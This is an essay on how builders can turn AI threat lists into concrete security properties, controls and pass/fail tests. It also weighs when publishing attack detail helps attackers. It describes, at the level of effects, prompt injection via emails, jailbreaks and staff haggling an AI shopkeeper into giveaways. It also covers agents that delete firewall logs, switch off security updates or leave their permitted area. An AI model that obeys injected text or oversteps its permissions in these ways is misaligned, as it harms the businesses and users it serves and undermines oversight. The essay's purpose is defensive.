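# Turning AI threat lists into defences without publishing attack instructions

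## From a threat list to a defence, and who gains when it is published

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Assistants answer users, and many also read data, call tools (other programs, such as a booking system) and take actions on a user's behalf. Early customer service chatbots passed any request involving an account to a human employee. *When AI Agents Take Actions* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies now connect assistants directly to their back-end systems and let them issue refunds and change account details. The car rental firm Hertz already sends half of its phone interactions through AI voice, according to Fortune's *Almost 80% of Americans Prefer Human Agents* (2026).

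An assistant that can pay out money gives people a standing reason and an opportunity to make it misbehave. The term "adversarial pressure" refers to that reason and opportunity without specifying a method. One method is prompt injection, in which an assistant treats text from an untrusted source as instructions. For example, text in a job applicant's CV could steer the software scoring it. Another is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards exist to block. A jailbreaker talks to the model directly, whereas the person behind a prompt injection may have no access to the assistant. Sometimes people can make an assistant misbehave just by haggling with it.

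Threat catalogues organise the ways a kind of system can fail or come under attack. The best known is from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. Each entry names a threat, but a builder also needs a security property and a control. A security property is a statement that must stay true of the system whatever an attacker does, and a control is a concrete measure that enforces the property or detects violations of it. For example, "Customers may talk the assistant into overpaying" is a threat, "No conversation can produce a refund of $1,000 or more" is a property, and a check in the payment service that rejects such refunds is a control. A builder can state the property in one sentence even though the threat has endless variants.

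### From pressure to acceptance test

Turning a threat into a working defence takes five steps. The first is to identify the pressure, meaning who would gain if the assistant misbehaved and what they would gain. The second is to name the asset under threat, which may be money, private records or the ability to send messages in the company's name. The third is to write down the property that must hold for that asset, and the fourth is to choose a control that enforces it. The fifth is an acceptance test, which checks that the control works and has a defined pass or fail result.

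Security engineers have long turned lists of threats into defences. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying IT products, a group of users can write a "protection profile" that sets out threats, security objectives and the requirements a product must meet. The profile is not tied to any particular implementation.

Operational detail is information specific enough to carry out an attack, such as exact wording, steps or code. Writers are most tempted to include it at the first step, because a transcript of a successful attack makes the pressure vivid. The later steps don't need it. Writers can identify the asset from who gains and what they gain, and can then write the property from the asset. A property that mentions particular wording is a warning sign, because it covers one attack but misses those worded differently.

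At the control step, the amount of attack detail needed depends on where the control sits. Developers can build a check on the action itself, outside the model, without knowing how someone might persuade the model to attempt that action. To build a classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers so that the system can block some of them, they need examples of what it should catch. A list of forbidden phrases is a cruder control that consists entirely of operational detail, and it works poorly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns builders against such lists because attackers can reword an attack endlessly, and recommends putting more effort into ordinary, predictable safeguards that limit what the system can do.

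The acceptance test depends on the control. A developer can test a check on actions by submitting the forbidden action. Testing a classifier requires somebody to write or collect attack texts, but the developer can keep those in a private test set and publish only the property being tested and the pass mark. When the harm lies in the answer itself, as with a jailbreak that extracts weapons advice, there is no payment or deletion to intercept, so a classifier or the model's own training has to prevent the harm.

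Indicators of compromise are not part of this chain. They are searchable traces of a particular attack, such as a file fingerprint or a network address. They help defenders check whether a known attack has already reached their systems, but do little to help them design systems that withstand future attacks.

### A support assistant that issues refunds

For example, an online shop might have an assistant that can issue refunds. Customers gain by persuading it to overpay, and the asset is the shop's money. The property is that no conversation can produce a refund of $1,000 or more. The payment service enforces this limit by rejecting any request for that amount or more, whatever its source. The test sends a $2,000 refund request directly to the payment service, without involving the assistant, so nobody has to write a persuasive message at any step. The system passes if the service refuses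 the request.

In June 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported on a small office shop run by a version of its model Claude. Staff persuaded the shopkeeper to issue numerous discount codes, and it gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company gave the shopkeeper an AI manager, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

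Both AIs ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots. Better instructions did eventually help, but by then the staff had also begun to tire of haggling, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the instructions. A second model looks like a weak financial control because it bases its decisions on what the first model passes along, so a persuasive story can sway it too.

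A fixed limit has no such weakness, and builders can buy one. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced on 3 March a service from Amazon's cloud-computing arm that checks an assistant's tool calls against written rules before they go through. In the introductory tutorial, AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, the rule permits refunds under $1,000. A gateway between the assistant and the refund tool intercepts each call and denies anything that no rule permits. The tutorial sends two requests straight to the gateway, one for $500, which should go through, and one for $2,000, which should not. The $500 request matters as much as the $2,000 one, because a control that blocked every refund would also pass the over-limit test. A careful tester would add $999 and $1,000, the whole-dollar amounts on either side of the limit.

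Instructing the assistant to respect the limit is not enough, because prompt injection or error can defeat any instruction that relies on the model to follow it, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. The post also distinguishes two kinds of values in a tool call, which helps in writing properties. The model supplies some, such as the quantity in an order, and can get them wrong. Others, such as a customer's membership tier, can come from a login token that the model cannot alter. A sound rule limits the values the model supplies and takes the rest from sources it cannot alter.

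The gateway protects only the calls that pass through it, so the limit does not apply if the assistant can reach the payment system by another route. This is a reason to put the check in the payment service itself. AWS makes the fair counterargument that companies have trouble auditing security checks scattered across many tools.

The property as written also fails to limit the total refunded. Three refunds of $900 would each pass, even though they add up to $2,700. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that can cap a running total, but they track only a single session, over at most 24 hours, and the total restarts from zero in a new session. A better property is that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid for it, regardless of the conversation. The payment service can enforce this from its own ledger, and the test submits a second refund on an order that the shop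 has already refunded in full.

A payment cap also does not limit what an assistant can promise. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, recounts *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight. Hinojosa also cites a social media post about a small UK business whose customer secured an 80% discount on an order worth thousands of pounds, but the order was then cancelled. The defence needs a separate property for what an assistant may promise, and the payment service cannot enforce it.

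The evidence so far suggests that hard checks make an assistant better at its job. Much of it comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations with written company policies. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a gate that compared each proposed change with the rules and the current database before it reached the airline tools. The gate refused 33 tool calls in 24 conversations. Of those calls, 14 were cancellations that the policy did not allow and 8 were compensation payments of the wrong amount. The share of conversations with a wrongful action fell by 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 30), and the share of tasks completed rose by 15 points (4 to 26). The assistant received each refusal as an ordinary error message, which probably let it go back and find the right action.

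*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports compatible results for three commercial models, whose task success held up while their compliance improved. The median check took less than a millisecond with 32 assistants running at once. None of these results come from tests against determined attackers. But the airline gate checks only the call, the rules and the database, so the persuasiveness of a conversation cannot change its output.

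It is less certain how much of a company's policy fits into such rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) turned the benchmark's retail, airline and telecom policies into 45 rules over 43 tools, but these cover only the part of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. Software drafted the rules and people corrected them. Two of the rules are stricter than the policy they came from.

### Who gains: Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

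Publishing the refund rule seems harmless, unlike publishing a message that beats a named assistant. Much of what defenders write falls between the two and is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. Deciding whether to publish it means estimating its uplift, which is what it lets attackers do beyond what they could already do, and weighing that against how much it helps defenders.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a framework for estimating whether publishing a piece of research will, on balance, promote or reduce the misuse it makes possible. The framework excludes the wider benefits of open science, so a finding that publication would promote misuse is a reason for caution but does not settle whether to publish.

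Shevlane and Dafoe use the term *counterfactual possession* for whether attackers already have the knowledge or would get it without the publication, by discovering it themselves or from one another. With software bugs they often would, because finding a bug is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe reject one popular argument of this kind, that somebody else will soon publish anyway. They say a researcher should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Possession matters for defenders too, since warning a company's staff about a weakness adds nothing if they already know about it.

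*Absorption and application capacity* is people's ability to use what they read. Ready-made code for exploiting a bug can let someone with very little expertise carry out an attack. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), an audit of research prototypes of AI hacking agents, found that at least 21, or 39%, came with public source code. Knowledge can also transfer from defence to attack, as when the design of a detection system helps an attacker avoid detection. Possession and capacity together imply that the people who gain most from a publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it.

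On the defenders' side, *resources for solution-finding* means the number of additional people or organisations who will work on a fix once they know about the problem. In an example the paper takes from the legal scholar Peter Swire, programmers start working on open-source code when they hear of a flaw in it, but an army that published the location of its land mines would learn little from outsiders.

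Fields differ most in the *availability of effective solutions*. A patch usually removes a software bug completely. Some viruses are hard to vaccinate against (HIV still had no vaccine when the paper appeared), so research that helps someone make such a virus is much less useful to defenders.

Even a good solution helps only if it reaches people, so the *difficulty or cost of propagating* it matters. A website's operator can correct its code once for all its users. But when a researcher published a weakness in master-key lock systems in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the systems building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

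That clash of customs is close to the paper's main point about AI. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared they would be used to mass-produce fake text. Both sides of the dispute that followed borrowed their vocabulary from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", now more usually called coordinated disclosure. Under this practice, the finder of a flaw tells the affected developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. OpenAI's critics cited other maxims from the field, that attackers will build the thing regardless and that defenders need to study it. Two master's students at Brown University replicated and published a version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

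Shevlane and Dafoe answer that these maxims work for software because programmers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch fully fixes the problem, and automatic updates install it everywhere. Misuse of AI tends to exploit social habits instead. In their example, criminals committed fraud by using speech generation to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud relied on people's trust in a familiar voice, which no update can remove. Detectors help only in part, since attackers can train their systems to evade them, and running a detector on every call might mean surveillance and false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that publishing AI research will fairly often do more to help misuse than to prevent it, and that this happens more often than with software flaws.

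Later accounts have changed that claim slightly. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, present it as a conclusion that open-source release favours attackers more as models grow more capable. The 2020 argument rests on the difficulty of patching society and depends little on growing capability. But Seger and colleagues also give their own reasons, which apply better to AI assistants because they concern the model itself. Developers poorly understand how advanced models work inside, so they may struggle to find the source of a failure. The models' outputs are also partly random, and a model cannot reliably distinguish an injected instruction from ordinary input.

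### A bug with a patch and a weakness without one

David C's comparison of SQL injection and prompt injection is a good test of the argument. In SQL injection, an attacker gets a website's database to run a piece of data as a command. Prompt injection looks like the same attack on a language model, but it can't be fixed in the same way. Developers can remove the database flaw at its root by using parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because everything in its prompt is text from which to predict the next token (a word or part of one). David C thinks a complete fix for prompt injection may never come.

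| Factor | SQL injection flaw in a website | Susceptibility to prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Do attackers already have it? | Often, since many can find such flaws themselves | The general weakness, yes; a text that works on a given product, often not |
| Can they use it? | With some skill, or with someone else's code | A working text needs only copying |
| Who will work on a fix? | Any competent web developer | Model developers on the model, builders on its surroundings |
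| Is there an effective solution? | Yes, at the root | Only measures that lower the likelihood or the damage |
| Does it spread easily? | At once on one site, slowly across the web | Each product needs its own limits |

The comparison between SQL injection and prompt injection supports Shevlane and Dafoe on whether a fix exists. Attackers can use a working prompt injection text immediately, while defenders get only one example among endless rewordings. Shevlane and Dafoe's account is too optimistic about software, though. SQL injection had a complete remedy, but David C describes a decade of compromises and data leaks before better defaults made it rare. It takes time for everyone to install a patch, and AI models that can build an exploit from a published fix leave less time to do so.

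The lack of a fix is also a strong reason to withhold the working text, but hardly a reason to withhold the property or the control. Attackers have known since 2022 that language models confuse data with instructions, so stating the weakness plainly gives them almost no help. The refund limit is an effective solution in the framework's sense, even though nobody has repaired the model. It holds whatever the model does, and any shop can adopt it.

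Attackers can use some of that knowledge too. A customer who learns that the limit is $1,000 knows to ask for $999. The shop can publish the rule without the number, but either way it should set the limit at an amount it can afford to lose.

### Whether research rewards attack over defence

If properties and controls are safer to publish than attacks, it would help to have more research on them. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, May 2026) argues that the incentives instead favour attacks. An attack paper has to show only one failure, perhaps on one version of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, while keeping the system useful. Universities can demonstrate a break with few resources, but hardening a production system often falls to companies, which have little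 reason to publish their methods.

The evidence is a count of citations. Zhang found that 16 review papers on AI security together cite 644 distinct attack papers and 518 distinct defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang could also compute a ratio for 15 of a second set of 21 surveys. Those ratios averaged 2.15 and ranged from about 0.3 to 5.1.

The 1.24 ratio of attacks to defences depends a good deal on which reviews happened to exist. One review, on attacks against models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defences. Another, on defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. If a paper is counted once for each review that cites it, the 16 reviews cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.40. That ratio falls to 1.10 without the first review and rises to 1.92 without the second. The result also depends on how papers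 are labelled. Zhang, for example, classifies techniques that shield people from facial recognition as attacks.

The balance between attack and defence papers varies by venue. Security venues account for 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers. All four leading security conferences publish more attacks than defences, with ratios ranging from 1.95 to 1 at ACM CCS to 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security. The big general AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) lean slightly towards defence, while the computer-vision conferences lean heavily towards attack. Each community may have its own idea of what deserves publication, or authors may simply send their defence papers to the AI conferences. Distinguishing between these explanations would require submission and acceptance figures, which citation counts cannot provide. Zhang's case about incentives is therefore plausible, but it rests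 more on argument than on the numbers.

Zhang considers two objections. The first is that a young field may need to map its threats before it can defend against them. Zhang replies that the gap widened during the field's main period of growth, when one would expect it to close, and that the threats in some areas are already well mapped. The second is that usable defences exist on paper but nobody turns them into working protection. Zhang concedes much of this, and extends the call for defence papers to include deployment engineering, maintenance and better ways for companies to share what they learn. The second objection is probably right about the shop with the refund assistant, which can find the rule in a tutorial but still has to set the limit, close any route around it and rerun the $2,000 test whenever the system changes.

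## What the OWASP list and government guidance tell builders of assistants

The refund example dealt with a single threat. A builder who wants to know what else could go wrong will probably turn to public documents, which come in two main kinds. OWASP's threat catalogues rank risks and explain each one. Government cyber agencies organise their advice around what to do, from design to daily operation. Both start from much the same threats, and the agencies tell builders to use OWASP's material when working out what an attacker might try. Either kind is most useful to a builder when it leads to a test that a system can pass or fail.

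### How OWASP ranks the risks

OWASP has two Top 10 lists for AI. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose current edition came out on 3 August 2026, covers products built on large language models (LLMs). The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, covers agents, which plan and act with little supervision. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing for agents, explains that OWASP's LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application. Once the model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and trigger consequences elsewhere, the risk belongs on the agentic list. Many real incidents fall on the boundary, as one involving a refund assistant would, so OWASP advises builders to read both lists.

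Hundreds of AI security experts contributed to the 2026 LLM list, according to OWASP (2026). Cyber Security News names the project leads as Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros. Both work for security companies, and other security companies sponsor the project. That gives the people involved an interest in making AI risks look serious, although much of the advice costs nothing to follow because it consists of taking things away from the assistant. OWASP (2025) says the agentic list's review board includes members from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The risks on that list include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and poisoned memory, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*.

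Earlier editions of the LLM list relied entirely on a community vote. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and could classify 6,639 of them (86%). The vote counted for three quarters of each risk's score and the incidents for one quarter, so the data could move an entry a few places but could not overturn a strong vote.

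Prompt injection ranked first again, though it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation, meaning wrong but believable output that a person or program relies on, ranked seventh. It was near the top by incident count but near the bottom in the vote. Excessive agency, which ranked similarly in the vote and the incident counts, rose from sixth to third.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that the count of prompt injections is low because teams fight the problem hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but people recording an incident might also file it under its result, such as leaked data, without knowing that an injected instruction caused it. The counts don't show which explanation is correct.

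For a builder, the entries matter more than their ranking. The 2026 guide contains explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations, and OWASP (2026) also maps the risks to other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. The document has grown from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. Respan suggests going through all ten entries and naming the product feature that makes each risk possible. If there is no such feature, either the risk is out of scope or somebody has overlooked something. Respan also advises recording the edition, since LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption. Without the year, readers of a test plan could look up the wrong risk.

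### Excessive agency, from threat to test

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions when a model produces unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. The definition applies whatever the cause, which could be a prompt injection, a compromised agent elsewhere in the system, or a poor model that made something up. A builder turning a threat into an acceptance test can therefore state a property the action must satisfy without predicting what would cause the action.

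The entry gives three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The 2026 edition accordingly advises giving the assistant fewer tools, narrowing what each tool can do, and reducing the permissions behind it.

Anyone who can email an employee could influence an assistant that summarises the employee's inbox. Some of these people would gain from reading the employee's private messages or sending mail in the employee's name, so those messages and the ability to send mail are the assets to protect. The table links OWASP's three mitigations to tests, and adds one for autonomy in case the company later lets the assistant send replies.

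| Mitigation | Security property | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools | The assistant can call the mail reader and no other tool | Compare the installed tools with the approved list, then call an unlisted tool. Pass if the lists match and the call fails |
| Narrower functions | The mail reader cannot send, forward or delete | Request each operation directly. Pass if all three fail and an ordinary read succeeds |
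| Fewer permissions | The assistant's credential can only read the current user's mailbox | Use the credential on the mail server to send a message and to open a colleague's mailbox. Pass if the server refuses both |
| Less autonomy | No message leaves until the user has approved that exact message | Submit one message without approval and another that differs from the approved version. Pass if neither leaves |

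The tests for functions and permissions look alike, but a system can pass one and fail the other. In one of Respan's examples, a tool that should only read a database connects through an account that can also change and delete records. Requests through the tool would not reveal the fault, so the tester has to use the account itself, as an attacker might after finding another route to the database. OWASP gives a similar example, in which a tool for reading one user's documents connects through an account that can open everyone's.

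None of the four tests requires an attack text, but the builder has to write down what the assistant needs for its job before testing whether it has only "the minimum necessary". The entry's examples help with this. For instance, OWASP says that an assistant with no need to fetch web pages should not have a tool that fetches them, which is easy to turn into a test.

The 2026 edition also recommends sending privileged calls through a rule-based policy engine that rechecks each call's intent and arguments when the call runs. Arguments are easy to test, as with the refund limit. Intent is harder to test because a rule can check whether the user approved a payment, but not whether the user understood it.

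Several other entries are almost as easy to turn into tests. Under supply chain, Respan says that signatures and file hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) provide assurance that a model's documentation cannot. A builder can change one byte of a model file and check that the system refuses to load it. The entry on vector and embedding weaknesses covers the search systems that fetch documents for a model, which sometimes return one customer's documents to another. The builder can place a harmless document in one customer's account and search for it from a second account, and the system passes if the search finds nothing. Unbounded consumption means runaway use that exhausts money or computing capacity, and the remedy includes a hard spending limit. Only the builder can choose the amount, but it is easy to test that the system stops when it reaches the limit.

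Poisoning and misinformation are much harder to test. A model trained on corrupted data can behave normally until a particular trigger appears, so a clean result from routine tests proves little. OWASP recommends countering misinformation by requiring outputs to rest on authoritative and current sources. A builder can check that every answer cites a source, but judging whether the answers are accurate enough requires measuring error rates and deciding how many errors to accept.

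OWASP's central advice on prompt injection is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. In effect, the builder's defence then depends on the tests for excessive agency and on the structure of the surrounding system. OWASP does not intend the list to be a full test method, and publishes a separate AI Testing Guide and a guide to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

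### What the attack scenarios add

The definition and the mitigations were enough to produce the tests in the table, so it is unclear why the entries need attack scenarios. In a typical scenario for excessive agency, described only by its effect, an incoming email leads a mail assistant to send private messages to an outsider.

Even at that level, the scenario shows a defender that the adversary needs only an employee's address, not an account with the company. The definition leaves this out. The scenario also shows that reading and sending mail are each reasonable powers for an assistant but dangerous together. A manager who has to approve the cost of removing a popular feature will probably find the scenario more persuasive than a list of root causes.

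OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a companion guide to threats and mitigations, adds that an assistant may chain tools in ways that get round the restrictions on each. For example, it may retrieve sensitive data with one tool and then include it in an answer that the wrong person can see. Tests of single tools would miss this. A builder can place a harmless marked record where the assistant can read it, run the whole system, and check that the record never reaches anyone without permission to see it. This is weaker evidence than a refusal from the mail server, since a record that isn't exposed in a hundred runs could still leak in the next one.

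The same guide describes the "confused deputy", an assistant with more privileges than its user. The user can get it to do things they could not do directly. The remedy is to check the user's own authorisation for each action. To test this, a builder can use a junior employee's account to request a restricted record, once directly and once through the assistant. Both requests should fail. A builder could work out the remedy and the test from a description of who gains access to what, without knowing how the user got the assistant to act.

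Attackers gain much less from scenarios at this level of detail. Most already know that an email can mislead an assistant. They would still need wording that works on a particular product, and a target whose assistant can read and send email. A novice might learn that mail assistants are worth attacking. If OWASP also printed a working attack email, attackers could copy it, and the four tests in the table would not change.

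OWASP also publishes something more specific than scenarios, a public code repository of agents that contributors deliberately made vulnerable, using popular development frameworks. These agents are most likely to help developers who want to watch a failure happen and then fix it. Attackers could practise on them too, but would probably gain less because the contributors planted the flaws and the agents are not any company's product.

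Commercial testing creates riskier material because it records attacks that worked. Respan's software attacks a customer's own agent, adapts when the agent refuses, and stores each confirmed finding with the successful prompt and an OWASP identifier. The customer needs the prompt to fix the fault and retest, but the identifier and result are enough for a public report. Each campaign also produces a "resistance rate". Respan cautions that this rate summarises one run, with one scope and budget, and that testers should report any category they did not reach as untested. A high rate therefore gives weaker assurance than a mail server that blocks sending.

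### What six cyber agencies advise

On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), announced guidance written with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is for organisations that design, build, deploy or run agents. It gives more direct advice than OWASP's lists on whether to use an agent at all. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. Taken literally, this advice would rule out many of the assistants that companies already allow to move money.

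The guidance sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates each with a scenario:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In the scenario, an attacker who compromises a minor tool inherits a procurement agent's powers, and can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.
- Design and configuration risks come from decisions that builders make before launch. A customer support agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and an attacker moves from there into billing and refunds.
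- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in unexpected or harmful ways. An agent whose goal is to keep a system running might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks arise from the connections between agents and tools. One agent's invented output becomes another's accepted fact, and errors spread.
- Accountability risks make failures hard to trace. Several agents contribute to a mistaken payment, and the scattered logs do not show which one caused it.

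In the main scenario for behaviour risks, an agent installs software patches. An insider gets it to delete firewall logs as well, because the agent has permission to delete them and nothing checks whether the insider does. The agencies print the wording of the insider's request. Attackers learn almost nothing from it, since it is an ordinary instruction with an extra task added, but it doesn't help defenders either. Builders need to know that the agent could write to the logs and that the insider was outside the privileged IT group. Elsewhere, the guidance describes two controls that would have prevented the damage. One denies agents write access to logs, and the other holds any request to delete logs until a human has reviewed it.

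The agencies recommend more than a hundred practices, grouped by the stages of designing, developing, deploying and operating an agent. The main ones are to give each agent its own verifiable identity, keep its privileges to a minimum, require human approval for high-impact actions, isolate agents from one another, monitor everything they do, and extend their autonomy gradually. The table shows, for a sample of the practices, how much each one helps a tester.

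| Practice | Test | What the builder must add |
|---|---|---|
| Deny access to any agent or key missing from a trusted registry | Connect with an unregistered key and expect a refusal | Nothing |
| Give agents no write access to logs | Try to change a log entry with the agent's credential and expect a refusal | Nothing |
| Verify authorisation on every request | Withdraw a permission during a session, repeat the call and expect a refusal | Nothing |
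| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Submit such an action without approval and expect a refusal | A list of the actions that count |
| Interrupt long-running tasks | Run a harmless task past the limit and expect it to stop | The limit |
| Filter malicious instructions out of inputs | Run a private set of attack texts and count the misses | The texts and an acceptable miss rate |

The third row corresponds to the customer support scenario, in which the agent kept using its permissions from start-up. This is a good example of a useful scenario, because a tester who reads it knows to change the permission during a session rather than before it.

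For the fourth row, the agencies give system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that need approval. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. The list of actions that need approval should therefore be stored where the agent cannot edit it, and builders can test whether it is.

Other practices give a tester little to check. Organisations should "upskill", use interpretability tools to explain agents' decisions, and confirm that the system correctly interprets intent. These aims may be sensible, but two competent testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same system. The agencies acknowledge part of the problem, saying that methods for evaluating agents' security are still evolving, that results may change with small differences in wording, and that such gaps can make reliable validation nearly impossible.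 This is a good reason to put the effort into the controls in the first three rows, where the tester deals with an ordinary server.

The advice to have a second agent check new tasks against policy deserves some caution, because the AI manager in Anthropic's office shop was so lenient. The agencies recommend this check as one layer among several, and for high-stakes actions they want human approval as well as agreement between agents. A builder could reasonably use a second agent to flag problems, but should not treat its approval as enough to let a task proceed.

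The agencies recommend OWASP's material for threat modelling, but they say OWASP's 2025 LLM list and MITRE ATLAS concentrate on weaknesses of language models and so may not cover some attacks specific to agents. This criticism was already a little out of date in May, because OWASP had published its agentic list five months earlier. The agencies include that list among their further resources.

### Ten practices for agents that exceed their instructions

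The second government document deals with agents that go wrong without an attacker's help. On 16 October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The document calls these systems "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order told federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence".

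The ten practices follow the course of an incident. Organisations first build technical controls and prepare their staff to respond. They monitor for unexpected activity and check that the monitoring works. During an incident, they preserve the evidence, shut the activity down, and verify that containment holds before restarting. The remaining three practices cover reporting to affected parties, to government and to the public.

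The headings are too general to test, but the detail beneath them is often specific. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should limit agents' network access to an approved list of destinations and route the traffic through a monitored gateway. They should place "canaries", planted items that no legitimate task would touch, to reveal an agent that has left its permitted area. They should also have shutdown policies for unintended activity and for cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

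A tester can check all of these practices. From inside the agent's environment, the tester requests an unapproved address and expects the gateway to block and record the attempt. Touching a canary should raise an alert, and switching off a monitor should trigger the response set out in the shutdown policy. The recovery practice is the closest to a ready-made acceptance test because it lists what operators should confirm is working before they restart any agent: monitors, logging, network restrictions, shutdown mechanisms and other layers of containment. The builder still has to decide how quickly an alert must arrive or a shutdown must finish.

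NIST, NSA and CISA say only that these practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy customer-facing assistants. Their definition of an incident is also narrow, covering only significant actions that break the operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this excludes actions produced by prompt injection, because the agencies treat them as instructed.

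OWASP's definition of excessive agency, by contrast, applies whatever made the model misbehave. This makes it better for testing, because when an assistant starts sending out private files, nobody yet knows whether it misread its task or followed an instruction hidden in a document, and the network restriction has to stop the files in both cases. The narrower definition makes more sense for reporting, where the agencies want to learn how often agents exceed their instructions unprompted. A company that runs an assistant can adopt the controls without using the narrower definition.

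An executive of the security company Mitiga makes a related complaint in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The executive says that about half of the incidents AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party, while the practices are written mainly for the developers. The document recommends monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The executive suggests that the system receiving an agent's request should keep its own log, out of the agent's reach, and that investigators should verify the agent's account of events. Mitiga has services to sell, but the advice is sound. The shop from the refund example could check its assistant's record of the refunds it issued against the payment service's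 ledger.

### Risk lists, control baselines and the Agent Control Standard

Critics often object that lists like OWASP's describe risks without setting a control baseline, meaning a minimum set of measures that every system must have. CyberSaint states that neither of the two lists is a compliance framework, and OWASP likewise presents its documents as awareness and guidance. But Respan notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat the lists as a baseline anyway. A supplier can then mark "excessive agency" as addressed on a questionnaire when it has only added a sentence to the assistant's instructions.

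For ordinary web applications, OWASP names the risks in its Top 10 and lists specific controls to verify in a separate, much longer document, the Application Security Verification Standard. Baselines for AI also exist outside OWASP. The six agencies' reading list includes *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, from the European standards body ETSI.

In September 2026, OWASP addressed agents by announcing that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard. *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes a specification for how platforms that run agents should expose "hooks", points where outside software can inspect what an agent is doing, and how to enforce safety policies through those hooks while the agent runs. A company would write a rule once, declaring what it permits, and could then apply it on any platform that supports the standard. The AWS gateway from the refund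 example does a similar job for tool calls on Amazon's own service.

The Agent Control Standard launched in May 2026 as an independent open-source project, not as a reply to OWASP's critics. According to the announcement on Business Wire, no single company owns or controls it. The people behind it are largely the same as those at OWASP, though. TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* names two coordinators from the security company Zenity, one of whom, Rock Lambros, co-leads OWASP's 2026 LLM list. OWASP presents the standard as a way to extend its existing guidance towards enforcement.

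It does make testing easier. If every platform offers a hook before each tool call, a tester can submit a forbidden call and expect a refusal, and the same test will work after the company changes platforms. It is less clear how soon builders can rely on this. A copy of the Agent Control Standard's code from before the donation includes a roadmap. The roadmap lists instrumentation, which lets people observe an agent, in the first version, but support for denying or modifying the agent's actions only in the third. With a hook that can only observe calls, the shop would detect an improper refund after paying it.

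Even with full support for refusals, the standard specifies where a rule runs, but the company decides what the rule contains. A shop could adopt the standard and still write a rule that permits refunds of any size.

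## Design rules that limit prompt injection without describing an attack

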